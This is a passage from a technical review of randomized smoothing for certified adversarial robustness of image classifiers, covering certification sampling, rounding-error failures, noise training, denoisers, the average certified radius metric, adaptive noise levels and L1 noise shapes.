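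Early stopping keeps the per-input guarantee for the chosen radius. The user loses only information about how far beyond that radius the prediction might be robust. Inputs with p_A very close to the threshold can still need a great many votes.

### Better intervals and a Lipschitz-based radius

Voráček also improves the interval for a fixed sample. The Clopper-Pearson bound is more conservative than α requires, because a count of votes has only n + 1 possible values. If p_A is above α^(1/n), the bound can never exceed it, so the failure probability is 0 rather than α. Voráček adds a random number to the calculation to make the failure probability exactly α for every p_A. No valid interval for a vote count can do better, but the gain is modest. For 100,000 unanimous votes, the median radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

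The full radius formula can give a larger gain on inputs where several classes share the vote, but it also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Nobody knows in advance which class is the true runner-up, so the bounds for all classes must hold at once. The standard solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, this leaves one millionth per class.

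Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by partitioning the classes into buckets. They use the small first sample to assign one bucket to the leading class, one to the runner-up and one to all the rest. If the last bucket has more votes than the runner-up, they split off individual classes from it. They then draw a fresh sample and divide α by the number of buckets, typically three to five. This keeps the full guarantee, because no class can have a larger share than the bucket that contains it. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the largest radius is 2.99σ if α is divided among 1,000 classes, and 3.16σ if it is divided among three buckets.

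Their larger, Lipschitz-based radius requires a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, which Delattre and colleagues estimate by using gradient ascent to search for the steepest change near x. If the search misses the steepest point, the radius comes out too large. Multiplying the layers' individual limits gives a limit that is certain to hold, but for an ordinary network it is too large to be useful. For a ResNet-110 trained at σ = 0.5, the search gave 19 and the multiplication gave about ten billion. The two figures were close, at 4.8 and 6, only for a network designed to change slowly. Delattre and colleagues therefore present the accuracy they get from the search as an approximation that helps explain why smoothed models resist attacks better than their certificates indicate.

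### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed to avoid the noisy copies altogether. Their method runs the network once, on the clean input, and approximates what noise would do:

1. Treat all layers except the last as linear around x, and use their derivatives at x to calculate how noise changes the last layer's inputs.
2. Treat the last layer's weights as uncertain, and approximate the resulting class scores by a Gaussian distribution.
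3. Convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often class A has the highest probability, and use this count in place of the votes in CERTIFY.

This takes 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, the time for one compact network falls from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

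Lin and colleagues write that the method preserves formal guarantees, but the confidence bound covers only the random draws in step 4, not errors in the first three steps. A theorem in the paper limits the error of step 3 if the scores vary little under noise, but the limit contains an unspecified constant, and the method does not subtract the limit from p_A. The linear approximation in step 1 is justified for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 length of 28, half the distance between an all-black and an all-white image.

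The paper's own comparison indicates that the errors are large. For a ResNet-110 trained without noise, standard sampling at σ = 0.5 certifies 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0, which is below the accuracy of random guessing. The paper reports 85.4% for the new method at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1. Certification at radius 1 requires the correct class to receive at least 97.7% of the noisy votes, a majority that standard sampling could hardly miss because it counts those votes directly. The supposed lower bound on p_A must therefore be above the true value for about two thirds of the images. A better explanation for the gap is that the new method's radii are not certificates for the smoothed classifier, although Lin and colleagues read it as evidence that their method does not need training with noise. The radius theorem does not apply to the approximation itself either, because the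 approximation's probabilities are not averages of a fixed function over Gaussian noise.

### Proxy certificates

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explicitly give up the per-input guarantee and prove a weaker one. Their method, ProxC, uses one noisy copy of the input instead of a large sample. It accepts a prediction if the network's score for the predicted class on that copy exceeds a threshold.

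ProxC sets the threshold using a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs. It runs the full smoothing certificate once on each input. Only inputs that fail this certificate can lead to a false approval, where the proxy approves a prediction that an attack has changed. ProxC then chooses the lowest threshold at which it approves noisy copies of the inputs that failed rarely enough.

The limit on false approvals in the calibration set has to allow for attacks on future inputs. Suppose the permitted rate of false approvals is 5%, with σ = 0.5. An attack of length r = 0.14 can raise an approval rate of 2.7% to 5%, by the same half-space calculation that gives the certified radius, so the rate on the calibration set must stay below 2.7%. With 500 inputs, and one extra approval that the method adds as a correction, this permits 12 approvals. At r = 0.75 the limit is 0.08%. The correction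 alone amounts to 0.2%, so the basic method can approve nothing at that radius.

The 5% is an average over future inputs, over possible calibration sets and over the noise. It differs from the α of CERTIFY in several ways:

- Errors can concentrate on certain inputs. The rate may exceed 5% for a rare class, and an individual input may be far more likely than that to receive a false approval.
- The calibration inputs and the future inputs, before any attack, must come from the same distribution. An attacker may alter an input within the radius but may not choose which kinds of input arrive.
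- The 5% refers to all inputs, including rejected ones. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be false.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the full certificate used 2,000 runs of the network per image and certified 70% of images at r = 0.14. ProxC used 51 runs, 50 of them to find the predicted class, and approved 56%. Its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. At r = 0.5, the full certificate certified 55% of images and ProxC approved 29%. A combined version runs the full certificate only when ProxC rejects an input. It approved 72% of images at r = 0.14 with an average of 829 runs, but that 72% includes ProxC's false approvals, so the guarantee still holds only on average.

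Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets. It does not suit decisions where each person affected needs their own guarantee.

### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein show that the resulting rounding errors can make a certificate badly wrong.

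For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding noise of −4.98 to the input 5.00 gives 0.02. Every noisy copy of 5.00 that falls near zero is a multiple of 0.01. Noisy copies of the input 0 can take values such as 0.0123, which no noisy copy of 5.00 can equal. In theory, the two distributions of noisy copies overlap, but on this computer the digits of a value can be enough to identify which input it came from.

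Voráček and Hein built a classifier that takes a number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly x. It returned class 1 for all 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255, which gave a certified radius of 1.26 at σ = 0.5. It returned class 1 for only 46% of noisy copies of 0, so the smoothed prediction there is class 0. The two inputs are only 0.82 apart, so the prediction changes within the radius that was certified.

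The effect is stronger for images because each pixel gives another chance to tell the clouds apart. If a noisy value at one position has a 99% chance of being reachable from a second image, the chance that this holds at all 1,536 positions is about two in ten million. Voráček and Hein constructed a two-class classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a dishonest company could pass a robustness inspection this way if it knew the test images.

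The repair changes how the procedure generates noisy copies. It needs only a source of fair coin tosses, and for inputs with a fixed set of levels, such as ordinary digital images, it runs at essentially the same speed. In tests on normal classifiers, the sound certificates were very similar to the usual ones. The known failures come from classifiers built to exploit rounding, but the usual procedure cannot rule out the same failure occurring by accident in another model.

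Rounding also affects certificates that use no noise. It can make the distance formula for linear classifiers return a value slightly larger than the true distance. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited this error in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. They found adversarial examples inside the computed radius for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers, and for up to 15% of the inputs to a neural network certified by a conventional verifier. These rates apply when ordinary software also measures the size of the perturbation, and they were lower but not zero with a rigorous measurement.

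Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is unreliable, because the rounding error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues instead use interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for the result of every operation, and report the lower limit of the radius. For smoothing, this would make the final calculation of σΦ⁻¹ safe, but it would not prevent the failure Voráček and Hein found, which arises earlier, when the computer adds noise to the input.

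## How can a smoothed classifier be made more accurate?

The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is proportional to the noise level σ, but more noise obscures more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and p_A falls. If pixel intensities range from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 1 has a standard deviation equal to the difference between black and white.

### The trade-off between accuracy and radius

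Cohen and colleagues measured this effect in 2019 by training and certifying a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet at three noise levels. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, list these certified accuracies for the method, in per cent.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
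| 0.5 | 57.2 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 32.6 | 26.0 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

Summaries of the 2019 results usually give certified accuracies of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, but each figure requires a different σ. For a given σ, certified accuracy drops to zero at large radii because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. With 100,000 samples and σ = 0.25, that limit is 0.95.

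Certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the correct class to get 97.7% of the vote at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1. More noise therefore lowers the required majority but makes the images harder for the base classifier to classify. On ImageNet, the second effect is larger at this radius, and accuracy falls from 49.4% to 37.8%.

The radius theorem holds for any base classifier, so developers can change the network. There are three main ways to raise p_A at a given σ.

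### Training on noisy images

An ordinary network often misclassifies images with as much noise as smoothing adds, because it was not trained on such images. Lin and colleagues show that training only on clean images sharply lowers certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

To improve accuracy, Cohen and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to every training image each time it was used, with the same σ as in certification. Let q be the score between 0 and 1 that the network gives the correct class on one noisy copy. Training minimises the average of −log q over many copies. Because −log is convex, this average is never smaller than −log of the average q. For two copies with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the average loss is 1.20, while −log 0.5 is 0.69. A low training loss therefore guarantees a high average score for the correct class under noise. This average score differs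 from p_A, which is a share of votes, but the two usually rise together.

This approach requires a separate training run for each σ and makes the network less accurate on clean images. It also rules out certifying someone else's trained model without retraining it.

### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Random noise rarely points in the direction that does most harm. Salman and colleagues therefore combined noise with adversarial training in 2019, in a method called SmoothAdv. For each training image x, it proceeds as follows:

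1. Draw a few noise vectors.
2. Search within a small L2 distance of x for the image x′ on which the correct class has the lowest average score over these noise vectors.
3. Train the base classifier to give the correct class on noisy copies of x′.

Step 2 attacks the smoothed classifier, whereas ordinary adversarial training attacks the base classifier. It uses average scores because a tiny change to the image does not change the vote count, so the count cannot guide the search. The search is approximate, as in any adversarial training, but this does not weaken the guarantee because the certificate still comes from counting votes after training. A poor search only produces a model with smaller radii.

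In the ImageNet comparison by Sun and colleagues, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49.4% to 55.5% at a radius of 0.5, from 37.2% to 43.3% at 1.0 and from 12.2% to 19.7% at 3.0. Accuracy at radius 0 fell slightly, for example from 57.2% to 53.6% at σ = 0.5.

### Placing a denoiser before the classifier

The third approach denoises the image before classifying it. If D is a denoiser, the base classifier becomes f(D(x + ε)). The procedure still adds noise to the original image, and D and f together are a function of the noisy image, so the radius theorem applies unchanged, however well the denoiser works.

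Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches called super-pixels and gives every pixel the average of its patch. Averaging n independent noise values divides their standard deviation by √n. With about 50 pixels per patch, as in the paper's ImageNet test, noise of σ = 0.5 would shrink to about 0.07 if the choice of patches did not depend on the noise. The method certified more images than plain smoothing at the same σ, but the ImageNet test covered only ten of the 1,000 classes. Large patches also erase detail that the classifier needs.

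In 2020, Hadi Salman and others trained a neural network as the denoiser and called the method denoised smoothing. It worked best when they trained the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer instead of the exact pixels. The method could certify an existing classifier without retraining it, but it did not improve on noise training. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 41% at a radius of 0.5 and 19% at 1.0, compared with 43% and 22% for the 2019 method, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025).

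Better denoisers came from image generation. A diffusion model is a network that learns to generate images by removing noise. In training, step t mixes a clean image x with standard Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε.

The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, and the network learns to predict ε from x_t. Dividing x_t by √a gives x + √((1 − a)/a) · ε, which is exactly the kind of noisy copy that smoothing uses. Nicholas Carlini and others exploited this match in a paper published in 2023. For each noisy copy, their method takes four steps:

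1. Find the step t at which √((1 − a)/a) equals σ. For σ = 0.5, this is the step with a = 0.8, if both models use the same pixel scale.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √a to obtain x_t, and let the diffusion model predict the noise. Call the prediction ε̂.
3. Remove the predicted noise to get the estimate x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a) · ε̂)/√a.
4. Give x̂ to an ordinary image classifier.

Diffusion models normally generate images in many small steps. Carlini and others used only one step, because many steps take longer and let errors accumulate. The diffusion model and the classifier can both be networks that someone else has already trained for other purposes.

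### Adapting the classifier to the denoiser

The denoised image is not the clean image. Substituting x_t into the formula for x̂ gives

x̂ − x = σ · (ε − ε̂),

so the remaining error is the mistake in the noise prediction, multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues denoised 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the results lay further from the originals as σ grew, both in L2 distance and in a measure of visual similarity. The classifier then has to work on a kind of image it was not trained on, a problem known as covariate shift.

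Carlini and others reduced the problem by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune it on the denoiser's worst mistakes instead. They draw random noise, change it by one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, denoise the resulting image and train the classifier to label it correctly. Their comparison on ImageNet gives these certified accuracies, in per cent:

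| Classifier after the diffusion denoiser | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on denoised images | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on the worst mistakes | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The test used only 100 images, so the last row's gain over the middle row at radius 1.0 is five images. The improvement over the unadapted classifier is larger and appears at every radius.

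Denoisers do not improve accuracy on every dataset. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same paper lists 98.2% at a radius of 0.5 for SmoothMix, a training method without a denoiser, and at most 94.6% for its own method. When images are simple, a network trained on noisy images has little to gain from a denoiser, and the denoiser adds errors of its own.

Running a large diffusion model on thousands of noisy copies is also slow. DensePure, which takes several denoising steps and then a majority vote, needs up to 52 minutes for one ImageNet image on an NVIDIA A800 card, according to *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025). *Consistency Purification* (2024) uses a consistency model, which is trained to map every point on a diffusion model's path from noise to a clean image directly to that image, so it can denoise each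 copy in one run.

Lei and colleagues train one network to classify a noisy image in a single run, without a separate denoiser. They first add the same noise vector to an image at two neighbouring strengths and train the network to represent both versions similarly, while keeping the representations of different images apart. Repeating this over all noise strengths links even very noisy versions to the clean image. They then fine-tune the network with class labels. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was on average 5.3 percentage points higher than that of Carlini's method, and up to 11.6 points higher at large radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation per prediction.

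### Certified accuracies reported in 2025 and 2026

The next table sets two results from 2025 beside noise training alone. They are strong results but not necessarily records.

| Dataset | Radius | Noise training alone | Later result | σ of later result | Source of later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 62.8% | 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 23.8% | 46.6% | 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
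| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 6.0% | 20.6% | 1.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49.4% | 74% | 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37.2% | 64% | 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19.4% | 40% | 1.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12.2% | 29% | 1.0 | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

The σ values for Hedayatnia and colleagues on CIFAR-10 are inferred from the accuracy at radius 0 that the paper lists beside each result. Part of the progress on ImageNet comes from larger models. The 2019 figures are for a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters, while the later system uses a denoiser with 552 million and a classifier with 87 million. On CIFAR-10, the 2025 method's advantage is at larger radii. At radius 0.5, the same paper reports 63.4% for SmoothAdv, slightly more than for the 2025 method.

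*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses random components inside the network as well as noise on the input. It reports certified accuracy of 56.7% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 36.8% at 1.0. Tables of such results need checking, because the paper also reports 36.5% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.25, where a vote of 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 0.95.

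Results like that depend on the paper's second certificate, which assumes that the whole network can at most double the distance between two inputs. The paper infers this from its argument that each block at most doubles the distance, but the inference is invalid because two such blocks can together quadruple it.

### Why the average certified radius misleads

Comparing methods at many radii and noise levels is awkward, so since 2020 many papers have used a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those based the claim on ACR alone.

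Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high ACR. Suppose a classifier always returns the most common class. With K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the images, and its vote on those is unanimous. The certified radius for a unanimous vote grows without limit as the number of votes increases, so the ACR does too.

One example has two equally common classes, σ = 1 and a permitted failure probability of α = 0.001. It compares a constant classifier with one that gives the correct class 90% of the vote on every image.

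| Votes per image | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR of the 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of votes grows, although neither classifier has changed. The constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 votes. At 100,000 votes, its average certified radius (ACR) is about 1.9, compared with 1.3 for a classifier that is right on every image.

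With more classes, the theorem's warning is mainly theoretical. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a constant classifier at σ = 1 with 100,000 votes has an ACR of 0.38. It would need more than 10¹⁷ votes per image to reach 0.844, the best value in the paper.

A greater practical problem is that ACR rewards improvements on easy images far more than on hard ones. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image adds about the same amount, even though it also corrects the prediction, and raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

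Sun and colleagues then examined whether this preference had affected training methods. At σ = 0.5, they measured how strongly each training image influences the network's parameters. On average, easy images, those with p_A above one half, had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones in plain noise training, and 4.28 times in CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the newer methods left more images with p_A below one half than plain noise training did.

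They also tested whether concentrating on easy images is enough to produce a high ACR. Starting from plain noise training, they made three changes:

- Partway through training, they discarded all images with p_A below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. At σ = 1, only 58% of the training images remained.
- They showed the network the remaining images more often if their estimated certified radius was larger.
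- For images that the network already classified correctly under noise, they searched for noise of the same length that would still cause a mistake, and trained on that.

The resulting models had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent at σ = 1.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 6.0 |
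| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7 | 36.9 | 30.5 | 18.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 19.3 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 20.6 |

The last model's accuracy is almost ten percentage points lower than that of a model trained with plain noise, but its average certified radius (ACR) is more than 50% higher. On ImageNet, the method was tested without the second change and achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier gain in ACR.

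The newer methods in the table are useful where large perturbations are expected, because they certify about three times as many images at a radius of 2.0. But a single average does not show which images are lost in exchange. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well but never learns certain difficult faces. Such losses can also fall unevenly across classes.

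They propose two replacements. If all methods use the same number of votes and the same α, papers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each radius. If the number of votes may vary, papers should report the distribution of p_A over the test images, measured with a large sample such as 100,000 votes per image. One model is then clearly better than another at the same σ only if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, its p_A exceeds the threshold on a larger share of the images.

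The distribution also lets a user predict certified accuracy for a different number of votes without running the network again. Suppose the user takes only 100 votes per image, at σ = 1 and α = 0.01, and wants a radius of 0.5. An image then needs a p_A of about 0.81. For the model trained on easy images, 31.6% of the test images exceed this value, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%.

### Why the noise level cannot simply follow the input

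The best σ varies from image to image, because some images stay recognisable under heavier noise than others. But the radius theorem does not apply if we try several values on each input and keep the one with the largest radius. The theorem compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ, using the same σ for both. If σ depends on the input, the classifier may use a different σ at x + δ.

A toy example with a single number as input shows the failure. Let f return B between 0.2 and 0.8 and A everywhere else. Suppose a tuning rule assigns σ = 1 to the input 0 and σ = 0.1 to the input 0.5. At 0, class A receives 79% of the vote, and the formula gives a radius of 0.81. At 0.5, class B wins with 99.7% of the vote, even though 0.5 is within that radius of 0.

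In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) recognise this danger in earlier methods. In one version of their own system, UCAN, a small network chooses the noise for each image, with a separate level for every pixel. They argue that this version is sound because the certificate keeps the noise chosen for the clean image x fixed for every altered version of x.

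That proof applies to a classifier whose noise settings stay fixed at those chosen for x, but a deployed system receives only the altered image, x + δ. It would have to choose the noise from that image, as UCAN's own prediction procedure does, and the certificate does not cover that choice. UCAN's two other versions avoid this problem because they use the same noise settings for all images.

In 2022, Peter Súkeník and others investigated whether a proof could allow σ to vary a little. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes their result as showing that proofs based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma permit so little variation in σ that the method can hardly adapt to the input.

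The reason is that a high-dimensional Gaussian noise vector has a nearly constant length for a given σ. With d coordinates, the length is close to σ√d and varies by only about 0.7σ from one draw to the next. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, noise at σ = 1 has a length of about 55, give or take 0.7. A classifier that measured this length could detect even a small change in σ, and the proof has to allow for such a classifier.

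Suppose A has 99% of the vote at x. In the worst case, the classifier returns B for exactly the longest 1% of noise vectors. If σ increases by 3%, half of the new noise vectors are at least that long, and A loses its majority even if the image has not changed. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 numbers, an increase of 0.4% is enough. Reducing σ causes the same problem if the classifier returns B for the shortest vectors instead. Such a proof therefore cannot cover a choice between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, which differ by far more than these percentages.

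### Dual Randomized Smoothing

In December 2025, Sun, Mao and Vechev proposed a way to avoid comparing different noise levels. Their theorem allows σ to vary over the input space, as long as it is constant near the input x. Let R_σ be a radius around x within which σ stays the same, and let R_c be the ordinary certified radius for that σ. The prediction is then constant within the smaller of the two radii. Inside that distance, the classifier is identical to one with a fixed σ, so the original theorem applies regardless of how σ varies further away.

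Earlier methods made σ locally constant by storing a region around each test input and reusing that input's σ for later inputs in the region. The answer for one input could then depend on which inputs came before it, and the system could not process inputs in parallel.

Dual Randomized Smoothing obtains R_σ from a second smoothed classifier, whose classes are the permitted noise levels. On CIFAR-10 these are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The procedure for an input x is:

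1. Add noise at a fixed level, σ = 1, to many copies of x. For each copy, a small network predicts which noise level would suit the image best.
2. Take the winning noise level, and compute R_σ from its share of the vote.
3. Smooth the image classifier with this noise level, and compute the predicted class and R_c.
4. Return the class and the smaller radius.

For example, if 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25 receive the same class, R_c is 0.58. If only 60% of the first-stage votes were for σ = 0.25, R_σ is 0.25, and the final radius is also 0.25. Each stage may fail with probability α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α. This stricter limit barely reduces R_c. With a measured vote share of 99% at σ = 1 and 100,000 votes, R_c falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

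The small network's training data comes from computing the certified radius of each training image at every permitted noise level, using only 100 votes. The radii are then turned into soft labels, which give more weight to levels with larger radii. If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets 71% of the weight. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%, because a wrong choice would do little harm. Finally, the image classifier is fine-tuned at the noise levels that the small network selects.

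The theorem is sound, and the authors have formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean. The accuracy gains are less clear. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. Multiscale, an earlier method, always selects the largest σ that yields a certificate.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
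| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun, Mao and Vechev emphasise that the dual method improves on Multiscale, by 7 percentage points at a radius of 1.0. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5, even though the fixed-σ classifier had no fine-tuning. The dual method also certifies some images at 2.0, where the fixed level certifies none. It suits a user who wants one system for both small and large perturbations and accepts slightly lower accuracy at each.

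The loss is likely because the original trade-off also applies to the first stage, which has to identify images that need little noise from heavily noised copies. Adding 0.75 as a fourth permitted noise level on CIFAR-10 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 41.3% to 35.0%. This fits the explanation, since a clear majority is harder to reach with more options.

The extra stage raises certification time by about 60%, from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 votes. Training needs more computation, as finding the best noise level for every ImageNet training image took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

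### Adapting in several noisy steps

The privacy rule for combining noisy steps offers another way to adapt to the input. The 2024 method of Lyu and colleagues can use the first noisy version of an image to determine, for example, which parts of the second to focus on. However, Sun, Mao and Vechev point out that the method divides a fixed noise budget and cannot vary the total from image to image. It also targets L∞ changes, not L2.

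*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the idea to diffusion models and L2 changes, and tests it on 250 ImageNet images at noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0. One variant had the highest clean accuracy in the comparison. Taking a majority vote over five denoised versions rather than one lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy. With two classes, a vote of five raises a 90% chance of the correct answer to 99% but lowers a 40% chance to 32%, so easy images gain a larger radius while hard ones become less likely to receive the correct class.

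## Which noise protects against which kind of change?

Gaussian noise certifies a ball in L2 distance, but noise of another shape certifies a different set. For example, Hong and colleagues give each coordinate its own noise level σ_i. Dividing each coordinate by its σ_i turns this into standard Gaussian noise, so the certificate covers every change δ with

√( (δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

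This perturbation set is an ellipsoid that is longest along the coordinates with the most noise. If p_A = 0.9 and two coordinates have noise levels of 1 and 0.25, the first may change by up to 1.28 and the second by up to 0.32, in each case if no other coordinate changes.

### Laplace and uniform noise for L1 changes

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|t|/λ) in each coordinate. A shift of L1 size r changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(r/λ). The classes other than A together have a share of 1 − p_A at x, so after the shift they have at most (1 − p_A) · e^(r/λ). A keeps its majority while this is below one half, which gives

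r < −λ log(2(1 − p_A)).

Uniform noise draws each coordinate's noise evenly between −λ and λ. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube, and those of x + δ fill a shifted cube. Where the cubes overlap, the two densities are equal, so a classifier can lose votes for A only in the part of the first cube outside the overlap. That part makes up at most r/(2λ) of the cube. A therefore keeps its majority if p_A − r/(2λ) > ½, or

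r < 2λ(p_A − ½).

The table compares the L1 radii when all three kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate.

| Noise | p_A = 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Laplace | 0.16 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |
| Uniform | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius for narrow majorities and the smallest for nearly unanimous votes.

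Greg Yang and others looked for the best noise shape in general in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. If the noise is uniform over some region, a small shift moves part of the region outside its old position, and A can lose votes only in that part. For a given volume, the best region loses the least under the worst permitted shift. In two dimensions, a square of area 1 loses 1% of its area when it moves 0.01 along one of its sides, while a disc of area 1 loses 1.13%. If both move 0.01 diagonally, the square loses 1.41% and the disc still loses 1.13%, so the disc is better against L2 changes. But the diagonal move has an L1 size of 0.0141, so the square never loses more than 1% per 0.01 of L1 size. The disc can lose 1.13%, so the square is better against L1 changes.

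In any number of dimensions, the best region is a cube for L1 and a ball for L2. Physicists call such shapes Wulff crystals, after a 1901 theory of how crystals minimise their surface energy. The proof that they give the best radius covers only predictions with a bare majority, but experiments support the choice more widely. At an L1 radius of 2 on ImageNet, uniform noise reached a certified accuracy of 42%, compared with 26% for Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to the base classifier learning better under uniform noise, and less to the larger radius for a given vote.

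None of the alternatives they tried beat Gaussian noise for L2 changes. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the square in the Gaussian formula exp(−r²/2σ²) with other powers and found almost identical radii in high dimensions. Yang's group had already observed that noise distributions give similar radii if their samples lie close to the same surface. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from these distributions lie close to the same sphere.

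### An exact certificate without sampling

The L1 guarantee can do without random sampling. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ_1 Certified Robustness*, replace added noise by random rounding. For each pixel value between 0 and 1, their method draws a threshold s evenly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5:

- If s is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 at s, and the pixel takes the midpoint of the part it lies in. With s = 0.6, a pixel value of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and 0.7 becomes 0.8.
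- If s is 1 or more, the pixel becomes 0.5, whatever its value was.

Two versions of a pixel that differ by δ_i round to the same value unless the threshold falls between them, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all pixels shows that the two rounded images differ with probability at most r/(2λ), where r is the L1 size of the change. This is the same limit as for uniform noise.

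Adding the probabilities is valid even if the thresholds depend on each other, so a single random number, plus a fixed offset for each pixel, can set all of them. Pixel values in a digital image are multiples of 1/255, so only about 510λ values of that number give different results. The method runs the base classifier once for each of these values and counts the votes exactly. The certificate therefore has no failure probability, and its radius is λ(p_A − p_B), with no allowance for sampling error.

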